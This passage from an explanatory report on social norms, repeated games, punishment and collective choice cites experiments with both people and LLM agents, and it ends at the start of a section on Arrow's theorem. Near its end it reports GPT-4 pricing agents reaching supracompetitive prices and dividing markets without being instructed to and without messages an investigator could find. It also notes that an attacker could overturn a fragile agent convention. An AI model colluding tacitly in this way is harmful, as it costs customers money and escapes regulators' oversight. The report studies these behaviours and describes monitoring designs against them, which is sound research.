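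Lewis's drivers only want to be on the same side of the road as everyone else, but following a social norm may require a sacrifice. Bicchieri argues that a norm can turn a mixed-motive game into a coordination game for those who accept it. For this to happen in the original ten-party example, each party's aversion to breaking the rule when enough others keep it would have to be greater than 3.5.

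People's willingness to comply depends on their beliefs about others, so correcting a false belief can change what they do even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose all ten parties in the game with exclusion are ready to comply if four others do, but nobody complies because each thinks only two others are ready. Publishing an accurate count to all ten could be enough to get them all to comply.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, reports an effect of this kind in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men the researchers surveyed in Riyadh privately approved of women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told some of them the true figure, and 32 percent of these men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the others. The method depends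 on hidden support, though. Where most people privately oppose a principle, an accurate count would discourage the few who favour it.

### Norms as shared signals

Sometimes a good rule has to require different things of different parties. When two cars reach a crossing at the same time, each driver wants to go while the other stops, and the worst result is for both to go. Game theorists call this game *chicken*.

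| | Column stops | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without a signal, the only equilibrium that treats both drivers alike is for each to go at random half the time. They then crash in a quarter of their meetings and earn 2 each on average. A traffic light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other raises the average to 2.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying if the other obeys, because stopping at red earns 1 instead of 0 and going on green earns 4 instead of 3.

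Robert Aumann called such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each party does best by following its own signal as long as the others follow theirs. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) builds on a theory by Morsky and Akçay that treats social norms this way. A norm prescribes what a party should do and describes what the other party will do. It can last only if following it is the best response to others who hold the same norm.

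A light that sometimes shows red to both drivers can do even better, because each gets 3 when both stop. But a driver who sees red then has some reason to go, since the other may have stopped too. By Puelma Touzel's formula, both drivers still obey if the light shows red to both no more than a third of the time. At that limit, they get about 2.67 each. A greater temptation to go lowers the limit, so the signal can support less cooperation. If going while the other stopped gave a driver 4.5 instead of 4, the limit would be a quarter.

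In a prisoner's dilemma a signal can't support any, because defecting is dominant whatever the signal shows.

### How a committed minority overturns a convention

Once a convention is established, nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it, but a few people who refuse to follow it may still overturn it. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random, and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. They saw only their own partner's choice and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

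The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up 21 percent of the population or less, and on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up 25 percent or more, and between 72 and 100 percent of the other members were using it. In one pair of groups, the one that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

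A quarter of a group can win over the other three quarters, even when everyone wants to match the majority, because each person sees only a small sample of the group. In the researchers' model, people remember about their last twelve partners and use the name that would have matched most of them. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, the chance that at least seven of someone's last twelve partners used it is about 1.4 percent. Anyone who has had such a run of partners switches to the new name, which makes others more likely to switch. With a minority of 20 percent, the chance is only about 0.4 percent, and people switch back faster than others join. For the same reason, the minority must be larger in the model when people have longer memories, though still well under half of the group.

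Centola and colleagues tested only ten groups, and they do not expect the 25 percent tipping point to hold everywhere. Earlier theoretical work had suggested 10 percent, and observers of gender conventions in company leadership had suggested 30 to 40 percent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point. Someone planning to change a convention would do better to measure those features than to aim for a quarter of the group.

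### Conventions among AI agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar experiment with LLM agents, which are programs that choose their actions by querying a large language model. Each group usually had 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. The agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five interactions, but the instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

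Groups of agents from all four models agreed on one letter, and those from three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. But some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference at the start.

The researchers traced this bias in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. With no memory, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 51 percent of the time. By their third interaction they picked it 56 percent of the time, because they responded differently to failure depending on which letter they had played first. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M in 85 percent of cases, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q in only 45 percent. These differences accumulated until most groups settled on the same letter. Testing the agents individually beforehand would not have revealed which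 letter.

The researchers also added committed agents to groups that had already agreed on a letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent, which is one agent in 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The figures are not strictly comparable across models, since the model with the 2 percent result played in larger groups and had a shorter memory. Still, the range is too wide to assume that the human figure applies to AI agents. An attacker could also easily change a convention that one agent can overturn.

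Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, objected that the training data contained such games and the models were reproducing the known result. When asked, the models identified the setup as a coordination game and predicted convergence. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the models had identified it as a two-player game, in which the best plan is to keep repeating whatever first succeeded. If every agent in a group did that, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. Memorisation also would not explain why committed agents could overturn an established letter.

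The reply is convincing about which letter wins and how groups switch to another. It does not show that training played no part in the agents' basic habit of repeating what worked and switching after a failure. This matters for using the agents as stand-ins for people, but less for predicting what AI agents will do, since they will behave the same way wherever they got the habit.

A later test gives more reason for caution. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with twelve small open-weight models, again in groups of 24. Conventions formed with ten of them. Six models reached agreement at the earliest point the test could detect. In the five of these with full records, the agents all chose the first name in the list from the first interaction, so they had no need to negotiate.

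Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in a different order. The same five models took between 75 and 129 interactions instead of 50, but still settled on the same name as one another. They evidently shared a preference for that name, which worked much like a Schelling focal point. Copies of the same model have an advantage over strangers here, and the result may not carry over to groups that mix different models.

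The tipping points also differed from the human ones. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models, of which two tipped at 20 percent and five needed 30 percent or more. With two other models, even a minority of 40 percent failed to change the convention. The two results at 20 percent are close to the human range of 21 to 25 percent, given that a single agent is about 4 percent of a group of 24. But whether a convention formed at all could depend on irrelevant details. One model formed conventions in 90 percent of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description. These were small models run by a single researcher, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

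### What a committed minority cannot do

The participants in these experiments had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they gave up nothing by switching to a different name once other people used it. Many ethical principles are different, because people have reasons to prefer some over others and must give something up to follow them.

In the original ten-party example, defecting remains dominant for the uncommitted parties however many others commit, because defectors also receive the benefit. If four parties committed, they would lose 0.5 each, and the six defectors would receive 4 each. Committed parties can tip the rest into complying only if something else, such as excluding defectors, has made compliance worthwhile once enough others comply.

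Even then, the number needed depends on the cost. With exclusion and a cost of 4.5, four committed parties are enough. With a cost of 8, a party gains by joining only once eight others have joined, although full compliance would still leave everyone better off by 2. A steerer who wants to rely on a committed minority therefore has to find out first whether the group is in a coordination game, and then how costly the principle is to follow. For AI developers, the first question is disputed.

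The experiments also do not show that the new convention will be better than the old one. The confederates won because they were stubborn and numerous enough, and the same method would work for a harmful rule.

### Good agents that do not fit together

Conventions can also fail when groups that each have a working convention meet. Suppose that two companies train AI agents to handle crossings with the payoffs in the table above. One company's agents learn that whoever comes from the north goes first, and the other's learn that whoever comes from the south does. Each company's agents do well among themselves, with an average payoff of 2.5, and none could gain by behaving differently.

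When agents from the two companies meet, half the time each comes from the direction its own rule favours, so both go and they crash. The other half of the time, both stop. They average 1.5 each, less than they would earn by ignoring their rules and choosing at random. Neither developer could find a fault by examining its own agent alone, because each agent plays a sound strategy, but the two strategies belong to different equilibria.

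Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Both companies may want their agents to be fair, but one may understand fairness as taking turns and the other as equal total gains. Coordination can also fail because agents hold different beliefs. In the stag hunt, each agent has to be more than 75 percent sure that the other will hunt the stag for joining to be the better choice. If the evidence leaves one agent 80 percent sure and the other 70 percent sure, the first hunts the stag alone and gets nothing, although both wanted the stag and both reasoned correctly from their beliefs.

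Companies that cannot agree on enough to build a single agent together may still be able to agree on a few conventions before they release their own agents, or at least on a procedure for the agents to follow when the stakes are highest. They would also have to test their agents against those of other companies, because an agent tested only against copies of itself will always meet agents that share its rule.

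## Repeated dealings, reputation and punishment

A group facing a true social dilemma can still enforce a principle without outside help if its members expect to meet again. Fishing crews return to the same lake, and AI developers release one system after another. A party that defects today can lose later because the others can change how they treat it.

How much that matters to a party depends on its *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes next round and 8.1 if it comes the round after. A party may discount later payoffs because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be a next round. A perfectly patient party that sees a 10 percent chance of the dealings ending after each round also has a δ of 0.9.

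Suppose the ten parties play their game round after round and can all see what everyone did. Each complies as long as everyone has complied so far, and defects forever after the first defection. Game theorists call this plan *grim trigger*. A party that keeps complying gets 5.5 in every round, worth 5.5/(1 − δ) altogether. A party that defects gets 9 once and 0 from then on. Complying is at least as good if

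5.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, which means δ ≥ 3.5/9, or about 0.39.

The threat is credible because no party gains by complying alone once everyone defects. No other punishment could get less patient parties to comply, because the other parties cannot push a defector's payoff below the 0 it gets when everyone defects.

The penalty does not have to last forever. If everyone defects for one round and then returns to complying, the penalty deters defection as long as δ is at least 0.64. With two rounds of defection, δ only has to be at least 0.44. Further rounds add little deterrence, and a short penalty does far less damage than a permanent one when somebody defects by mistake.

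Large groups can sustain compliance as long as every member sees what all the others do. With a hundred parties that each get 1 from every act of compliance, the threshold falls to about 0.04, because each party has much more to lose. If they instead divide a fixed 10 from each act, the threshold rises only to 0.44.

A known last round is a more serious problem. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so everyone defects in it. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, a defection in the round before also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation, which David Kreps and others worked out in the early 1980s, is that each player thinks the other might be someone who cooperates for reasons of their own. Even a selfish player then benefits from appearing to be such a person until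 near the end.

### Patience also supports bad arrangements

The *folk theorem* got its name because game theorists knew of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from each party's minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold it to when it does its best to resist. In the ten-party example, this minimum is 0. If the parties are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every party more than its minimum can arise in an equilibrium. Full compliance meets this condition, as do many other outcomes.

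| What the parties do | Average payoff per round | Smallest δ that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten comply in every round | 5.5 each | 0.39 |
| All ten comply in every second round | about 2.75 each | 0.62 |
| The same five comply in every round | 0.5 for those five, 5 for the rest | 0.875 |
| Nobody complies | 0 each | any |

In the third arrangement, five parties carry the other five indefinitely. If one of them stops, everybody defects from then on. The party that stops gains 3.5 once and loses 0.5 in every later round, so a patient party keeps carrying the others. More patience makes both this arrangement and full compliance easier to sustain. Repetition therefore makes a good principle possible without making it likely, and the group still has to settle on one equilibrium among many, as in a coordination game.

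Punishers also need a reason to punish. James Friedman had players punish by returning to an equilibrium of the single round, as the ten parties do, so punishing requires no sacrifice. Harsher penalties may hurt those who impose them. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that punishers must then face punishment if they hold back, as must anyone who fails to punish them, and so on indefinitely. For games with more than two players, they avoid this endless chain by rewarding parties that carried out a punishment. This works only if the group can raise one party's payoff without raising everyone else's along with it.

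### When defections are hard to see

The threshold of 0.39 assumes that everyone notices every defection. Suppose instead that the ten parties see only a shared alarm. It goes off with probability q if one party has defected and, by mistake, with probability p if all have complied. They defect forever once it sounds. Working through the same comparison gives

δ ≥ 3.5 / (9(1 − p) − 5.5(1 − q)).

| Chance that a defection sets off the alarm | Smallest δ, no false alarms | Smallest δ, 10% false alarms |
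|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 15% | 0.81 | none is high enough |

Under this rule, no amount of patience sustains compliance unless a defection is more than about 1.6 times as likely to set off the alarm as full compliance is. False alarms also lower the arrangement's value when nobody defects. With δ at 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent cuts it by almost half, because compliance ends after ten rounds on average.

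Cleverer rules can do better than this one, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that applies to all of them:

gain from defecting ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the party's payoff ).

*Detectability* measures how much a defection changes the probabilities of the signals the group receives. All three quantities are averages over the course of play. If detectability falls to a quarter of its value, δ/(1 − δ) has to be four times as large to keep the limit the same, which means raising a δ of 0.9 to about 0.97. The limit holds even if a neutral mediator collects every signal and advises each party privately, so a group can't get past it by pooling the reports it already has. A steerer who reaches the limit needs better evidence about each party's conduct or more patient parties.

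Size is again an obstacle, because in a large group one party's defection may hardly change a noisy total such as the level of a lake. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that when signals reveal almost nothing about any single player, play in every period must stay close to an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the ten parties' kind of game, that equilibrium is for everyone to defect. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that members cannot cooperate if the amount of information that monitoring can carry per member is much smaller than the rate at which they discount the future.

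A few stubborn members can have the same effect. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky studied anonymous players who meet at random, some of whom always take the same action. If the number of such players is uncertain in a suitably smooth way, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is impossible. In a follow-up, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation can withstand some defectors only if the other players can hold the defectors to a lower payoff than their own. Grim trigger fails this test because it punishes the nine compliers as hard as the defector. A group large enough to contain a stubborn defector therefore has to be able to tell its members apart to sustain cooperation.

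### Reputation among changing partners

When partners change, a wronged party may never get the chance to respond. Others can respond on its behalf if they know what happened. *Indirect reciprocity* means helping or refusing to help a party because of how it has treated others.

Suppose that in each round every party has one chance to help a random partner and one chance to be helped by someone else. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a rule for this setting in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). A party's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and others help only those whose score is high enough. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the party's last act.

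*Image scoring* gives parties a reason to help, but none to refuse a defector. A party that refuses a defector saves 1, but its own score drops, so its next partner refuses it and it loses 3. It does better to help everybody, unless it values the next round at less than a third of the present one. If everyone does that, defectors receive as much help as anyone without giving any. Mistakes also spread. If one party fails to help by accident, the next party refuses it and loses its own good score, then a third refuses the second, and so on.

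A *standing* rule, which Robert Sugden described in 1986, fixes this problem by taking into account why a party refused. A party loses its good standing if it refuses a partner in good standing, but not if it refuses one in bad standing. In the example, a party can now refuse a defector, save 1 and lose nothing. Refusing a partner in good standing still saves 1 and loses 3 in the next round, so helping such partners is worthwhile if δ is at least one third. A party that defected by mistake regains its standing by helping next time, and the chain of refusals stops at the first one.

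In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 combinations of a reputation rule and a way of acting on it. They found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that kept cooperation stable. All eight treat a party in good standing as justified in refusing to cooperate with one in bad standing.

These rules need more information than image scoring does, because an observer has to know both what a party did and its partner's standing at the time. If two observers disagree about the partner, one may see a justified refusal where the other sees a defection, and they will then disagree about the party that refused as well. In a 2001 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, people who refused to help a known refuser received less help afterwards, which suggests that others did not make the allowance a standing rule requires. A steerer who sets up a public record of conduct, such as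 ratings on a trading site, should therefore record the reason for each refusal along with the refusal itself.

### Who pays for punishment?

Someone who refuses to help a defector keeps the resources that helping would have taken. The ten parties cannot punish a defector this way, because nobody can exclude it from the public good. They need a separate penalty to single it out, and somebody has to give up resources to impose that penalty.

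Suppose that after each round any party may give up 1 to take 1 from a defector. Defecting gains 3.5, so it takes four punishers to deter it. If the defector then complies, every other party gains 1 per round whether or not it helped to punish, so each would rather leave the punishing to four others. This is *second-order free riding*, which means free riding on the enforcement of a principle instead of on the principle itself. Enforcement here is a threshold good, so naming the four punishers in advance helps, as naming the six compliers did earlier. Each of the four then gains from giving up 1 once if the defector goes on to comply for long enough.

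If everyone believes the threat of punishment, nobody defects and punishers lose almost nothing. They lose more when defectors are common, which is also when the group most needs punishment. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models this with three kinds of player. Defectors contribute nothing, cooperators contribute, and punishers contribute and also give up γ of their own payoff to reduce each defector's by a larger amount, β. A punisher therefore earns γ less than a cooperator for each defector in its group. If players copy whoever earns more, cooperators replace punishers as long as any defectors remain, and then nothing holds the defectors back. If there are no defectors, cooperators and punishers earn the same, and the share of punishers can shrink by chance without anyone noticing.

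People punish others even when it costs them money and earns them nothing back. For *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units per round, and every unit put in the pot returned 0.4 to each member. In some rounds, players could also pay to punish one another, with each unit they spent taking 3 from the target. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain from the target's later good behaviour. Even so, 84 percent of the students punished at least once, and most of the punishment went from people who had given more than average to people who had given less. About three quarters of the players gave 5 units or less in the last round without punishment, while more than three quarters gave 15 or more in the last round with it.

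That result depends on who punishes whom. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 people in 16 cities for *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), but kept the same groups together for ten rounds. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, many players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Contributions were lower where this *antisocial punishment*, as the researchers called it, was more common. Revenge is one likely motive, since free riders may guess that the generous members punished them. Antisocial punishment was also more frequent in countries with weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law. With 16 cities and mostly student players, that correlation can't show which causes which, but it is a good reason to ask whether a group's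 members agree on what deserves punishment before giving them the power to punish.

### Enforcement in fisheries, pastures and canals

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for groups that had solved these problems outside the laboratory. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries while others had failed. She found eight features that the lasting ones tended to have and the failures tended to lack:

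- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
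- Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
- Large systems build up from smaller ones, each with its own rules.

Several of these address the difficulties above. Small first penalties limit the damage from false alarms, and clear boundaries make it plain whose conduct the group has to watch. In at least two of the groups, monitoring also benefited whoever did it, so no one had to volunteer as a punisher. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Whoever had the right to a good spot that day would be there to notice an intruder and had good reason to object.

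Ostrom's cases were not a random sample, and a group that has lasted for centuries probably had other advantages too, but later work has mostly supported her. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good evidence for the principles, though they recommended splitting some of them into parts. Most of the groups had fairly stable membership and expected their children to use the same land or water. Their members were patient and knew one another, so they are a more favourable case than anonymous or fast-changing groups.

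### Sanctions among LLM agents

Early experiments suggest that AI agents often make little use of punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had run with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

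| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

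The best models contributed as much as people did, but they relied mainly on rewards, while people relied on punishment. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed nearly as much as the GPT-4o agents, but punishment used up all the gains from cooperation, and they earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues highlight that the models trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series, generally contributed less than the others. Some of these models justified this by pointing out that free riding earned more, which is correct in a group without sanctions. But the results are weak evidence that better reasoning makes agents free ride. The reasoning models all came from one company and date from early 2025, and two of the five versions had only a single run each. Agents also got new labels every round,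 so none could build a reputation.

The option to punish may not raise contributions among LLM agents, even when they use it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that this option raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of LLM agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next, so they did not take revenge. The agents answered in free text, and the program that converted their answers into numbers may have misread some decisions.

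Agents also don't seem to think of punishing one another when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of LLM agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs across three environments. Many proposed penalties, but only ones that the simulation or an overseer would carry out. None proposed that agents give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, although an evolutionary search over rules did find such a rule. Leaving enforcement to an overseer is sensible where one exists, but without one, nobody would impose these penalties.

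Agreement on a rule may influence these agents more than punishment does. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents shared a fish stock without being told how their payoffs worked. In each round, the agents chose how hard to fish, could pay to punish one another, saw how some of the others had done, and voted on a common rule they had written in ordinary language. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

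The researchers then removed parts of this set-up. Groups with neither the vote nor information about how others were doing lasted about 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions. Groups that could observe and imitate successful agents, but did not vote, lasted about 18. Groups that only voted lasted 27, and those whose agents started with selfish instructions lasted 38. Imitation probably hurt because the agents doing best at any moment tended to be the ones overfishing. These tests did not vary punishment, but Gupta and colleagues tested it with simple rule-following programs and found that the stock ran down faster once they switched punishment off.

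The same experiments are evidence against a general link between reasoning and free riding. When fish grew back quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often lasted close to the 50-round limit, significantly longer than groups of any other model. Groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted around 30 rounds. Some groups of smaller models failed because agents with altruistic instructions caught too little to live on.

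### Why enforcers die out

When users copy, replace or rewrite agents over time, a willingness to enforce a principle must also survive competition with agents that lack it. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies this with a simulated economy in which agents grow hops or barley and must trade with each other to make beer. Each agent decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. Agents that invest more spread faster, so those that give to humans are at a disadvantage. Before trading, each agent can read its partner's *constitution*, a short list of principles in plain language, and can refuse to trade.

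Suppose every agent shares with humans and trades only with others who share. A selfish agent then finds no partners. But an agent that shares and will trade with anyone loses nothing, because others check only whether it shares, not whether it checks its own partners. Such agents can spread, and once there are enough of them, selfish agents find partners again. Adding the rule "trade only with those who check" leaves the same problem one level up, because no one checks whether agents enforce the new rule. Chassang proves that every finite series of such rules has this weakness, which is second-order free riding in an evolving population.

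If agents trade only with partners whose constitution is as strict as their own, including this requirement, any weakening of the constitution counts as a violation. Rare defectors can then trade only with one another, and they die out. But strict enforcers do badly once they are in the minority, because they turn away most partners and still give away part of what they produce. If they give humans half the beer they produce, they outgrow selfish agents only while they make up more than two thirds of the population.

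That imbalance determines the outcome when constitutions keep changing at random. In Chassang's two-type model with rare changes, a population of ten that shares half its beer is under strict enforcement only about 0.2 percent of the time in the long run, and larger populations even less. Occasional mistakes lead hunters back to hare for a similar reason, as described earlier.

*Pragmatic* enforcers share with humans and refuse outsiders only when they are a large enough majority. When they are few, they behave like selfish agents and so do no worse than them. In the two-type model, they make up the whole population at least half the time in the long run, provided that they don't start sharing until they are numerous enough.

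Chassang tested four constitutions in simulations with 100 farms, 100 rounds and ten runs each. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions and rewrote the constitutions after every round.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer that went to humans | Total beer for humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
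| Also refuse partners who aren't selective | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The third constitution gave humans a larger share than the second but hardly more beer, because its agents refused so many useful trades. The pragmatic agents refused just as many and gave humans about a quarter more beer, but they still drifted. Sharing declined in all four treatments, and was down to about 6 percent in the last 20 rounds of the first three. In the model, a change from selfish to pragmatic is at least as likely as the reverse, but plain language offers many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it, so pragmatic enforcement slowed the decline without stopping it. The simulation sped up evolution, with 40 of the 100 farms changing hands each round, and a slower process might leave more time to intervene.

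The scheme also relies on agents being able to read one another's principles and trust that those principles guide behaviour. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge one another by observed choices, but this would bring back the problems of monitoring and reputation. Pragmatic enforcers defect while they are in the minority, so anyone who releases them has to accept that they will ignore the principle until enough others follow it, and has to trust them to notice when that happens.

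### Enforcing the wrong thing

These methods can enforce bad principles as well as good ones. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson considered strategies that punish both people who break a rule and people who fail to punish rule-breakers. Once such strategies are common, individuals do better by following the rule and punishing others, because failing to do either brings punishment. This holds whatever the rule requires, so if punishment is severe enough, a group can keep up a practice that harms every one of its members.

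A group can also enforce a rule that benefits its members at the expense of outsiders. In the first table of this report, let "comply" mean keeping prices high and "defect" mean undercutting. Two sellers get 2 each by keeping prices high, 1 each in a price war, and 3 for undercutting a rival that keeps its price up. The table doesn't include their customers' losses. If undercutting once starts a permanent price war, keeping prices high pays when δ is at least one half. Sellers who can see each other's prices and change their own every hour easily meet that condition, since the next round is only an hour away.

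Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that programs can find this equilibrium by trial and error. They had simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market without communicating. Two algorithms typically earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over normal competition. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This temporary punishment resembled the forgiving version of grim trigger. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, which made the danger seem remote.

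LLM agents need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, describes experiments in which pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market. The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, and the researchers traced the high prices partly to the agents' concern to avoid a price war. Also in 2024, Ryan Lin and colleagues found that LLM agents selling several products could divide the market, each specialising in different goods. A seller might cause either result without intending it, and the agents exchange no messages that an investigator could find.

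One response is to add an enforcer from outside the group. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a design by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues from the same year, in which one program watches the market for signs of collusion and another imposes penalties that increase with each stage. This design makes defecting from the cartel more attractive than complying with it. A regulator can also make the sellers' rule harder to enforce, for example by letting them see one another's prices only later or less exactly. Price cuts are then harder to detect, so each seller has more reason to undercut the others.

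## Agreeing on a principle when the parties rank principles differently

Repeated dealings can support almost any principle, so a group first has to agree on which one to enforce. Suppose three families share a lake and need a rule for dividing the catch. They consider equal shares (Equal), shares proportional to family size (Need), and shares proportional to past catches (History). Every family would be better off under any of these rules than under none, but the families rank the rules differently.

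| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Family 1** | Equal | Need | History |
| **Family 2** | Need | History | Equal |
| **Family 3** | History | Equal | Need |

Families 1 and 3 prefer Equal to Need, families 1 and 2 prefer Need to History, and families 2 and 3 prefer History to Equal. Each rule beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other, so the majority has no consistent ranking even though each family does. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

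If the families vote on two of the rules and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the outcome by deciding which rule to hold back until the second vote. The result is also open to challenge, because whichever rule the families adopt, two of them would rather replace it with another.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that he thought a procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking should meet:

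- *Unrestricted domain*: it works whatever rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

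Arrow proved in 1951 that no procedure meets all five when there are more than two options.

A special case shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the procedure treats all three families alike and all three rules alike. Independence then requires it to settle every two-to-one split in the same way. If the majority always wins, the table above produces a cycle, and if the minority always wins, it produces the reverse cycle. The only other possibility is to call every such split a tie, but this fails when the families' rankings are Equal–Need–History, Equal–History–Need and Need–Equal–History. Equal then ties with Need, and Need ties with History, so Equal should tie with History, yet all three families prefer Equal to History. Arrow showed that treating people or options unequally does not remove the conflict unless it makes somebody a dictator.

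### What each way out costs

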